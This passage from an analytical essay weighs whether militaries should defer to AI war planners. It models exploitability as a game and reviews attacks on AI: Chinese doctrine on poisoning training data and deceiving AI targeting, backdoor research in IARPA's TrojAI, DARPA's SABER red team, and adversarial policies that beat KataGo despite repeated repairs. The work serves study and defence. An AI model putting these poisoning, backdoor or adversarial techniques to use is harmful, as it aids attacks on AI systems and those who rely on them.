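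Exploitation makes it riskier to commit first. To get its rival to hold back, a military would have to make its deference known, but the rival would then also know that nobody will overrule the planner. The rival would have more reason to search for a flaw, and *x* might rise past 2.

When *x* is above 2, keeping human judgment is the dominant strategy, so both sides keep it and get 0 without needing a treaty or trust. A very exploitable planner is therefore safer for both sides than a moderately exploitable one. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, neither side has a reason to stop deferring, even though mutual deference leaves both increasingly worse off unless each recovers its losses by exploiting the other.

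The two sides may have different values of *x*. If *x* is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, A defers whatever B does, and B's best option is to keep its officers, even though it still loses 2. B would then want to improve its own planner or find more flaws in A's. The thresholds could also differ, because they depend on how much each side values speed. A weaker military may feel more pressure to defer, so it might accept a planner that a stronger one would reject.

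### Only the difference from human commands counts

Human staffs are exploitable too, so a list of ways to fool an AI planner is of little use for estimating *x* without a similar list for the staff it would replace. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of finding a usable flaw in the planner, and the flaw would cause a loss of 6. The planner's expected loss is 1.8. If the rival has the same chance of fooling a human staff, but would cause a loss of 3, the staff's expected loss is 0.9. The difference, *x*, is only 0.9, and deferring still dominates even though the planner's expected loss is twice the staff's. If the rival had only a 10% chance of fooling the staff, the staff's expected loss would be 0.3 and *x* would be 1.5, with no change in the planner.

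Plenty of evidence shows that human judgment in this field is poor. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an assessment of about 2,000 national security officials, found that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". Goldfarb and Lindsay blame Russia's intelligence failures over Ukraine in 2022 less on bad data than on the insularity of its leaders, though they doubt AI can fix that.

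Stephen Gerras and Andrew Hill, professors at the US Army War College, go further in *Meat Versus Machines*, rejecting the assumption that human intuition will always beat AI. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes as well as clinical experts did, or better. Experts who assessed the same information twice often reached different conclusions. Drawing on Daniel Kahneman, they argue that reliable intuition needs a predictable environment, repeated practice and prompt feedback. War rarely offers any of these, and it kills many of the people who might have learned from their mistakes.

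This is good evidence that officers make mistakes, but not that they are easier to exploit than a machine. Meehl's patients were not studying the formula to defeat it, as a rival would study an AI planner. Inconsistency makes experts less accurate but may also make them harder to predict, although an inconsistent staff's decisions are still far from random. An AI planner also has few real wars to learn from. It can train on thousands of simulated wars, but only against the enemies its developers imagined.

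The comparison also depends on whether officers who keep their own judgment still use it. A command that has come to accept the AI's plans by default is slower than one that fully defers and about as easy to exploit. In that comparison, *x* is close to zero and the case for full deference looks strong. The objection therefore has to assume that officers would actually reject a bad plan.

Such officers may become scarcer once a military starts to defer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference can erode people's ability to make complex assessments on their own. If so, *x* will fall over the years even if the planner doesn't improve, because the alternative is getting worse. A military might mistakenly adopt full deference when *x* was 2.5, then find ten years later that *x* had dropped to 0.5 and that going back would also be a mistake.

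### Acting on a guess

No government can measure *x* in peacetime, because it would have to know which flaws its rivals will find, how they will use them, and how its own officers would have coped with the same tricks. Public testing does little to narrow the range of *x*. According to the newsletter Code Project, defence benchmarks make up about 2% of all AI evaluation, and operational decision-making is largely outside any shared framework.

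A leader who accepts that *x* is uncertain can still go wrong by planning for its most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *x* is 0.5 and a 10% chance that it is 10, because the planner has a hidden flaw that would lose the war. A leader who plans for 0.5 will defer whatever the rival does. But the average is 1.45, and at that value the leader should keep human judgment if the rival defers. An overconfident leader would tend to dismiss the 10% chance, and evidence about security officials suggests that many leaders would be overconfident.

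*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that such errors follow a pattern. People first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it less than it deserves, and finally learn from experience what it can do. Leaders who expect too much would underestimate *x*, and commercial pressure could encourage this, since Lindsay notes that contractors and military services both gain from overselling AI. Leaders who trust the technology too little would overestimate *x*, much as leading Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted repeating rifles that already worked. The article also points out that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly, which is a reason to expect caution. But to correct their beliefs about *x*, leaders need experience against an enemy who is trying hard to exploit the planner, which years of routine use do not provide.

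Governments do worse if they underestimate *x* than if they overestimate it. If both believe that *x* is 0.5 and it is really 2.5, both defer and each gets −3.5, whereas each would have got 0 if both had kept their officers. If both believe that it is 2.5 and it is really 0.5, both keep human judgment and get 0, which is better than the −1.5 each would get if both knew the true value and deferred. Exaggerated fear of exploitation could thus keep both sides from deferring, until one of them discovered that its planner was safer than it had thought and gained 1.5 by deferring alone.

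The rival may have a better estimate of *x* than the military that defers. If the rival's researchers find a flaw, they have a strong reason to keep it secret until a war begins. Once the rival uses the flaw, the victim can stop deferring. That limits the damage in a long war but may come too late in a short one, which is the kind that advocates of speed expect.

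## The case that competition moves to attacking and protecting AI planners

Militaries can spend money to change *x*, the extra loss a military should expect from exploitation if it defers. A military that discovers a weakness in its planner can pay for hardening, which makes its own AI harder to mislead or attack, and for counter-AI, which is meant to make the rival's AI fail. A third view of the competition is that militaries will do both and keep deferring. They would treat the weakness much as they treat radio jamming, which armies respond to by buying better radios and their own jammers rather than going back to couriers.

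### What hardening does to the game

At *x* = 1.5, deferring is not dominant, because against a rival that defers it yields −2.5, while keeping human judgment yields −2. If hardening the planner halves *x* to 0.75 but lowers the payoff by *c*, a military that hardens and defers gets −1.75 − *c* against a rival that defers and 1.25 − *c* against one that keeps human judgment. Keeping human judgment yields −2 and 0 in those cases, so deferring dominates again if *c* is below 0.25.

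The rival then has a reason to push *x* back up. Suppose it gains whatever the defender loses to exploitation, and that research costing 0.1 uncovers a new flaw that raises *x* from 0.75 to 1.2. The rival spends 0.1 and gains 0.45. If another round of hardening costs 0.2 and brings *x* back to 0.75, the defender gets −1.95 with hardening and −2 if it returns to its officers, so it hardens again. Its spending on the first round doesn't affect the choice, because that money is gone either way.

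If both militaries harden their planners three times at 0.2 each time and search for new flaws twice at 0.1 each time, each military's payoff falls by 0.8. Each also loses 0.75 to exploitation but gains 0.75 from exploiting the other, so each ends up with −1.8, compared with −1 if neither planner had been exploitable and 0 if both had kept their officers. Every step was worthwhile at the time. But a leader who foresaw all three rounds of hardening would have put the total loss from deferring at 0.75 + 0.6 = 1.35, which is too large to justify deferring against a rival that defers.

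Hardening that takes few resources can also leave both sides worse off. When *x* is 2.5, both militaries keep their officers and get 0. If someone invents a method that cuts *x* to 0.75 and lowers its user's payoff by only 0.1, both will adopt it and defer, because it reduces the danger that had kept them from using the planners. Each will then get −1.1.

All this assumes that hardening works well. A method that only halved *x* from 2.5 to 1.25 would not make deferring dominant even if it were free. The third view therefore depends on how much protection hardening provides and how much it costs.

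### China prepares to attack AI and goes on adopting it

Chinese military writers have described how they would attack an opponent's AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, divides these attacks into operations against data, algorithms and computing power, and recommends carrying out all three at once. To corrupt data, troops can use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and engine vibration signatures of a different one, or slip false examples into the enemy system's training data. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to confuse the system's reward signals and send it on fruitless searches. To attack computing power, the army would strike data centres and their links, or flood the airwaves with noise to tie up the enemy's processors.

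Attacks on data and algorithms could lead an AI planner to produce a bad plan, whereas an attack on its computers would mostly leave the enemy without a plan. Officers who still planned by hand could continue slowly, but a headquarters that had fully deferred to AI for years might not be able to. Disabling the planner could then do as much harm as corrupting its plans.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tested this kind of deception at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. In a night exercise, the Red Force commander spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real targets. Blue fired on the decoy guns and saw smoke rise from them, but its fire gave away the positions of its own guns. As those guns began to move to avoid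 return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

The exercise is limited evidence about AI planners because Blue's AI helped choose targets and did not plan a campaign. The exercise also had no comparison force without AI, so nobody can tell whether the software made Blue easier to deceive.

Despite this, the PLA still wants to use AI. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found that the PLA expects significant advantages from AI in decision-making and other areas, but recognises that adversaries could manipulate it. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a Georgetown University study of procurement requests, found that the PLA was seeking decision-support systems for both strategic and tactical decisions. The PLA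 sees them partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Weak officers would lower the PLA's *x*, so it might accept a planner that other armies would reject.

But the PLA's idea of hardening includes human review, which doesn't fit the view that militaries will keep deferring fully to AI planners. PLA Daily has warned that commanders can become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the data behind it. It recommends adding deception to simulations and running wargames in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from the machine. Instructors could then see when and why an officer overrides a wrong algorithm. In 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei urged tight limits on AI in wartime and insisted that people keep authority over life-and-death decisions.

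If China trains its officers this way, it will protect its AI planners partly by not deferring to them fully. It is hard to know how well the training would work in a war. Officers in an exercise may expect a trick and look for it, and the PLA doubts the judgment of the same officers who are supposed to catch the AI's errors.

Chinese forces also practise detecting deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added fake targets to its drills so that pilots had to sort them from real ones, and a 2024 study proposed a way for underwater drones to recognise acoustic decoys and ignore them when attacking a ship. Chinese companies sell products for both attack and defence. One advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and another, RealAI, sells a tool that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model, so that its owner can test how well the model resists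 them. Defense One points out that such tools, though marketed as defensive, also help their users learn to attack. A rival that sees a military buying them can't tell whether they are for attack or defence, and may spend more on its own programmes in either case.

### What American programmes have found

American research gives some idea of how well hardening can protect models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a programme called GARD on making models robust against inputs crafted to fool them. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran a longer programme called TrojAI on backdoors, which are hidden faults that someone plants in a model and activates with a trigger.

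SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* gives an example of the backdoors that worried IARPA. A model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their uniforms could have a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Kristopher Reese, who managed IARPA's TrojAI program, estimated that the triggers in some of the models its testers built worked 90 to 95% of the time.

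TrojAI's researchers developed two main ways of finding backdoors. One is to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This is fast but works much less well on large models. The other, called trigger inversion, works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that reliably triggers it. This needs far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

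*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that defenders can reduce the threat but not eliminate it. Nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance, so the owner of a repaired model can't be sure that it is clean. Methods that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and adapting them took a lot of work. The researchers also found "natural" trojans, flaws that a model develops when it learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy can exploit such a flaw without access to the model's training.

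Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis". This is their most worrying verdict for AI planners, because militaries have begun to use such models in campaign planning. Traditional detection methods are impractical because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a particular word. The programme ended before reasoning models and AI agents had spread widely, so this verdict may be out of date. But it gives little support to the assumption that a military could halve a planner's *x* at a modest price. While TrojAI was winding down, Reese told SIGNAL Media that he hoped it would lead to something like antivirus software for AI models. If such a product worked on planners, hardening might become cheap enough to make deferring dominant.

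DARPA's newer programme, SABER, examines whether weaknesses found in laboratories matter on a battlefield. According to the programme's page, *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown. SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. DARPA (2025) told bidders it planned for the team to combine physical tricks and crafted inputs with hacking and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs the programme, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model itself. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings the sensors observe.

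SABER's schedule allows four months for planning and nine for tests on self-driving ground vehicles, after which the team repeats the work with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. The government awarded it on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The recent date suggests that most of the testing is still to come. Even good results would reveal little about AI planners, because misidentifying a road is a very different failure from misjudging a campaign.

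The third view has some historical support. *AI Integrity* (2026) calls for government red teams to try to compromise the models of leading AI companies, and cites as a precedent an earlier exercise whose findings led to what became US Cyber Command. The Pentagon responded to weaknesses in its networks by building an organisation to defend them and attack those of other countries, and it kept relying on computers. But this was an easier choice than continuing to defer fully to an AI planner, which decides what the orders are. The Pentagon could keep using networks to carry orders without giving up human judgment.

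### Whether attacks on AI are a new kind of threat

The precedent is more useful if attacking an AI system is much like hacking any other computer. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) comes close to that position. The Atlantic Council carried out the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, which funded it. Kunertova reviewed public documents and interviewed experts to map likely developments over the next decade. Scholars and policy experts then tested the assumptions in a closed workshop in Washington, using one case about autonomous weapons and one about a decision-support system. She used the results to write scenarios of how military AI might develop.

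She concluded that AI brings no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, but that an attack does more damage once commanders depend on the system to see what is happening and decide what to do. The experts thought the most likely attacks were blinding sensors, confusing algorithms with misinformation that fits no pattern, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. In her most plausible scenario, good cyber security and a reliable power supply keep the risks manageable.

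More surprisingly, the experts judged people to be the most vulnerable element of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, and then computing power. People fall for phishing and other manipulation, have biases, and lose skills as they delegate more work to machines. This ranking is a selected group's opinion, not a measurement. It also concerns people who work with AI, so it doesn't show that officers who plan without AI are easier to exploit than an AI planner.

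Under full deference, an enemy could still trick the engineer who updates the planner or the contractor who labels its data. A supporter could argue that removing the reviewing officer removes the weakest element, but it would also remove someone who might notice that something had gone wrong. Kunertova recommends keeping such officers and training them. She wants exercises to include ambiguous data and deliberate manipulation, so that troops learn to question an AI system's output without slowing down too much.

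Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, agree that testing AI should build on the methods of cyber security, but they argue that AI fails in new ways and often contains "unpatchable bugs". The cost of hardening depends on who is right. If the familiar remedies work, hardening may be cheap, because militaries already employ people who know how to apply them. If many flaws have no patch, a military has to work around them, for instance by filtering the planner's inputs, limiting what it may decide or having someone check its plans. The last two give up some of the deference that hardening was meant to preserve.

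TrojAI's results fit the second position better, at least for backdoors. But militaries already depend on ordinary software, which always has flaws. They can accept an unpatchable flaw in a planner if an enemy is unlikely to find it or can't do much with it.

### A country can attack planners without deferring to one

An attacker in this game does not need its own AI planner. Suppose A defers, B keeps human judgment, and *x* is 0.75 for A. If B gains whatever A loses to exploitation, B's result is −2 + 0.75 = −1.25. By spending 0.1 to raise A's *x* to 1.2, B improves its result to −0.9, which narrows the gap but still leaves B behind A.

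An essay in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication, argues that Australia should specialise in breaking other countries' AI systems because it can't match China or the United States in spending on military AI. It proposes two methods, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", which would exploit AI's need for data and its dependence on predictable behaviour.

Jacob Simpson had already proposed ways to do this in *Operations in deception*, a 2020 essay for The Forge. He considered a system that combines reports from many sensors, predicts an opponent's courses of action and recommends a response. An error at any stage carries into later ones. Because there is no data from future wars, the system's developers would have to train it partly on simulations that reflect their own beliefs about the opponent. Australia could therefore use traditional deception in peacetime to shape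 an adversary's beliefs, so that the adversary would in effect poison its own training data. Hackers could also insert false data directly.

During a war, knowledge of the enemy's software could also help a military avoid detection. In Simpson's example, Australia learns that the enemy's system treats a sudden rise in military transport flights as a sign of an attack, so it keeps its flights just below the level that would trigger a warning. If the system learns continuously, Australia could increase its flights slowly until the system classified a busy week as normal.

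Simpson expected poisoned training data to give only a brief advantage, because the system would learn from its mistakes. If he was right, deception would matter most at the start of a war, which is also when a military has the least time to reconsider deferring to the system. He was describing a type of system that the major powers were still developing, and his methods of deception remain proposals.

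### Why secrecy blunts restraint

The exploitability of AI planners can make militaries hold back only if their leaders know about it. But a rival has good reason to hide a working exploit until a war begins, so it might spend heavily on research on exploits without giving the other side any new reason for restraint.

Because states usually keep exploits secret, the absence of attacks in peacetime is poor evidence of safety. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival has a working exploit, and only a 5% chance that such a rival would reveal it before a war. If the leader sees no sign of an exploit, the probability that the rival has one falls only to 0.475/0.975, or about 49%. If the chance of revealing it were 50% instead, the probability would fall to 33%.

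Even after an attack, the victim may not realize that it was attacked. Kunertova notes that as AI systems grow more complex, it becomes hard to tell foreign interference from ordinary failure. A commander who loses a battle because of a bad plan might blame poor intelligence or a software fault that the next update should fix, and would then have no reason to suspect that the enemy could make the planner fail again.

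Defenders also have reasons for secrecy. Kunertova advises NATO to keep the inner workings of its sensitive AI systems opaque, so that an enemy can't judge what an attack would achieve. This might deter some attacks. But if NATO's testers found a serious weakness in a planner, they would have good reason to classify it, especially if no patch existed, and other countries would keep trusting similar planners. Kunertova wants NATO to keep its own ability to tell interference from failure, but that would help only NATO's leaders.

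TrojAI's final report is public, and IARPA made the program's datasets available to researchers around the world, so any defence ministry can learn that AI systems have weaknesses of this kind. But whether a rival has found one in a particular planner, and how much damage it could do, rem ​ains secret.

A military whose research uncovers a way to break its rival's planner also has reason to check its own for the same weakness, particularly if both rely on similar language models. It might then harden its planner or defer to it less, while the rival, unaware of the weakness, continues as before.

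### When a publicised failure could slow adoption

An attacker might sometimes want the enemy to realise that its AI was at fault, because the enemy would not otherwise lose trust in the system. For Simpson, that loss of trust is the main goal of counter-AI. He thought a single successful deception might damage trust permanently, so that commanders would second-guess the system's predictions and use it less.

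The deference game shows when an attacker might do better by revealing a flaw than by hiding it. Suppose both sides defer and B has found a flaw in A's planner. If B hides the flaw and uses it in a war, B gets −1 plus whatever A loses because of it, leaving aside any flaws in B's own planner. If B reveals the flaw and A returns to human judgment, B gets 2 as the only side that still defers. B therefore does better by hiding the flaw only if A would lose more than 3. For example, B gets 5 from hiding the flaw if A would lose 6, but only 1 if A would lose 2. On these numbers, attackers would publicise modest flaws and keep the most dangerous ones secret.

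That calculation assumes that A believes the warning and responds by deferring less. A might instead make the planner harder to attack, or dismiss the claim as a bluff meant to slow it down. The PLA responded to the danger of deception with more training and more counter-AI, and its public writings don't show that it slowed its adoption of AI. But a planner that sent a real division into a trap would do far more to change minds than an exercise in which nobody dies, and the losses would be hard to conceal even if the cause was easy to hide.

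In one of Kunertova's scenarios, AI brings no decisive military advantage, but hype about it makes leaders afraid of falling behind, so they rush autonomous prototypes forward before safety checks are finished. A military in that situation might see a rival's failure as an opportunity and keep its own failures quiet to avoid seeming weak.

Publicity would produce mutual restraint only if it changed beliefs on both sides. If a failure convinced A that its *x* was 2.5 while B still believed its own was 0.5, A would return to its officers' judgment and lose 2, and B would keep deferring to its AI planner. A flaw in a model that both militaries used would be more likely to restrain both. If it convinced both that *x* was above 2, both would keep human judgment, at least until one believed it had found a fix.

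## Whether very strong AI systems still have weaknesses an opponent can find

A supporter of full deference could accept that today's AI planners would be exploitable and still expect the problem to shrink as they improve. A planner far better than any general might have no flaws left that an enemy could find. No superhuman planner exists to test this on, but Go programs have been far stronger than the best human players for years, and between 2022 and 2025 researchers attacked them, repaired them and attacked them again.

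In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Players capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations. Programmers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates.

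Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimated that with 4,096 visits per move it was already much stronger than the best human players. Self-play should also have made it harder to exploit, since in every training game KataGo faced an opponent trying to win. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends with a strategy that nobody can exploit.

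### How a weak player beat KataGo

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. A way of playing that is trained solely to make a particular AI system blunder is called an adversarial policy. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its defeats. It could also query the copy's network about any position but not read the numbers inside the network.

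The researchers trained the adversary only on its own moves, rather than on both sides' moves as in self-play, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves.

The adversary started from a random network, which would have lost almost every game to KataGo at full strength. So the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo, and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won often enough. Once it could beat the final version with search turned off, they gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

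A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of its games after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers closed this loophole with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

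The new adversary exploits a deeper flaw. It leaves a small group of stones for KataGo to surround, and then encircles the ring of stones KataGo forms around them. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it passes up many chances to do so. The adversary then captures the whole ring at once, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

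The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits per move. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a graphics processor common in AI research). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later put the figure nearer 10%.

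The adversary defeats a Go program that beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so it can't be winning by playing better Go.

If each side plays black half the time, no opponent could win more than half the games against perfect play. KataGo's exploitability at this setting was therefore at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware, which is too slow for most uses of a Go program. But a military could take an hour over a major campaign decision, so deep search might be a more practical protection for an AI planner than it is for KataGo.

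KataGo's record did not reveal the ring blunder. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw before. After the adversary exposed the ring trick, one of the researchers, a strong player, learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server.

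### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers first tried to fix the weakness by training the program on it. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained versions, and it again won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

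Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was more training on known attacks, which KataGo's developers were already doing, partly with new ring positions that online players had discovered. Against the December 2023 network, a newly trained adversary used a different attack. It leads KataGo to give away two stones in a place where the rule against repeating an earlier position stops KataGo from recapturing, and a group that the adversary had lost comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. In February 2024, the developers added examples of it and of the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring.

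For the second defence, the researchers automated the contest and ran it for nine rounds. In each round they first trained KataGo against the latest adversary, using 18% of its games for this and the rest for ordinary self-play. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. But after nine rounds the final adversary could still beat the final KataGo. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions could also beat it, winning 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program.

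The third defence was a new architecture. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a network that can relate any two points on the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players when it searched deeply, and it won two of three games against professionals, but an adversary still beat it with a ring.

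| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None (2022 network) | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 network) | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Training on known attacks (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
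| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks that attacks take little compute. The transformer program had only 563 GPU-days of training. The adversary that beat it had more than four times as much, although most of that went into the original adversary it started from. The result does show that the flaw isn't limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes it, because a program that plays only against its equal may never have to learn about positions its equal would not create.

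The defences helped. After nine rounds, KataGo lost fewer games at 65,536 visits than the undefended network had lost at ten million. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the gift attack also became less effective as KataGo searched more. Attacks also came to require more computing. Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 18 times as much computing to find attacks as to defend against them.

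Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage despite that ratio. Protecting a program against a fixed attack takes little compute, but an attacker who adapts can find a new variant, usually with a small fraction of the compute used to train the program, and needs only one that works. People see little difference between the variants and find them about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often mishandled the next.

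Protection also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended KataGo of 2022 won 66% of games against the version that had been through nine rounds. At 4,096 visits, the most damaging known opponent of the protected program was therefore plain KataGo rather than the adversary. The program's known exploitability, which is a minimum estimate of its true exploitability, had fallen from 47 points to 16. Most of that improvement would remain even if an attacker used the best opponent available to the researchers.

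Results of this size could support either side of the dispute over deference. In the deference game, halving *x*, the expected loss from exploitation, makes deferring dominant again only if *x* was small enough to begin with. Hardening a system against exploitation also reduces its ordinary strength, and for KataGo that loss was considerable.

### Newer Go programs

The results of these tests may no longer apply to the best Go programs. The KataGo project announced strong new networks in March and April 2026, and its software now supports transformers. The announcements don't mention adversarial tests of the new networks, and no one appears to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The project rates its networks by having them play one another, and warns that this may inflate the ratings slightly. These games are also unlikely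 to reveal the ring flaw, because two programs trained in much the same way are unlikely to set that trap for each other.

An encouraging later result comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), in which Ju, Wu and colleagues built a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed, and had the original adversary play each one 30 times. It succeeded in about 70% of games against a conventional network and 24% against the hybrid. The hybrid also played ordinary Go better, so in this case the protection did not weaken its play.

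But Ju and colleagues do not report retraining the adversary against their hybrid, and retraining is what defeated the earlier defences. To save computing, they also trained both networks on a million games between strong human players instead of using self-play. The conventional network's 70% loss rate therefore suggests that self-play is not the whole cause of the flaw either. Human players rarely build such rings, so the network may have seen too few examples.

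### Exploitability in other games

Go is a poor model of war in that both players can see the whole board. Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions, hides each player's hand and the order of the deck. At the start of a battle, an opponent's hidden cards could be arranged in about 2¹⁰¹ ways. A program called ByteRL won both tracks of a 2022 competition in the game. Haluška and Schmid later trained a program to exploit it, which beat ByteRL in about 90% of games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) repeated the attack with the same result.

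Rubin then attacked his own program in the same way. ByteRL picks its moves without looking ahead, whereas Rubin's program guesses the opponent's hidden cards many times, tests its plans against each guess and chooses the plan with the best average result. The exploiter won 62% of games against a version that used 16 guesses and 69% against one that used 64. Perfect play would give each side half the games, so exploitability is at least the exploiter's win rate minus 50 points. That is at least 12 and 19 points for Rubin's two versions, compared with at least 40 for ByteRL.

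In ordinary games, the version with the lower exploitability was almost exactly as strong as ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. A military that compared the two only by win rate would have seen almost no difference. Rubin's result is limited because the searching programs knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, which made them harder to exploit. He also did not measure the exploitability of the version he entered under official time limits. His paper is a single-author preprint.

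Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained programs on small poker games and then let an attacker remove some of their legal moves. In the largest game, a program that lost 0.09 per hand with all its moves available lost 0.63 when moves disappeared at random, and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which moves to remove. In a smaller game, an attacker that could see only public information still did more damage than random removal. One program kept training while its moves were missing, but did not recover.

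Kujur's attacker removes the victim's options by changing the rules of the game. It spends no resources doing this, and it can remove a move in exactly the situations where the victim needs it most. A real enemy can also remove an option by blowing up a bridge, but it has to spend resources on each bridge and cannot put it back when its absence would help the other side. The experiment supports the modest point that damage depends heavily on which options an enemy attacks, and its small programs were far weaker than KataGo.

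Some training methods aim directly at low exploitability. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, produced programs that beat professional poker players. Another approximates unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest trying such methods in Go, or training programs against a varied population of opponents, but neither group tested these ideas. The leading search methods for hidden-information games also have to list every possibility for what is hidden. In the most popular form of poker, an opponent holds one of 1,326 possible pairs of cards, which is a manageable number. The card game that Rubin studied has far too many possibilities for these methods, and nobody could identify all the possibilities in a military campaign.

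Militaries have begun to use language models in planning. Research that Tseng and colleagues cited in 2024 found that language models, too, fail badly on inputs that attackers have refined to break them. The final report of the TrojAI programme, in 2026, was no more reassuring.

### From Go to war

The Go results show that a system far better than any human can still have flaws that a weak opponent can exploit. They are much weaker evidence about how often an enemy could find such a flaw in an AI planner and use it in a war.

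The biggest difference between attacking KataGo and attacking an AI strategic planner is the attacker's chance to practise. KataGo's adversary could lose as many games as it needed to against an opponent that never changed, and it could learn from the clear score at the end of each game. An enemy general gets a few campaigns, and he may not know for months whether a manoeuvre worked, or why. With a copy of the planner he could practise in simulation, but a trick that worked there might depend on a mistake in the simulation and fail in a real war. The Go researchers did not have this problem, because their training games followed the same rules as the games that counted.

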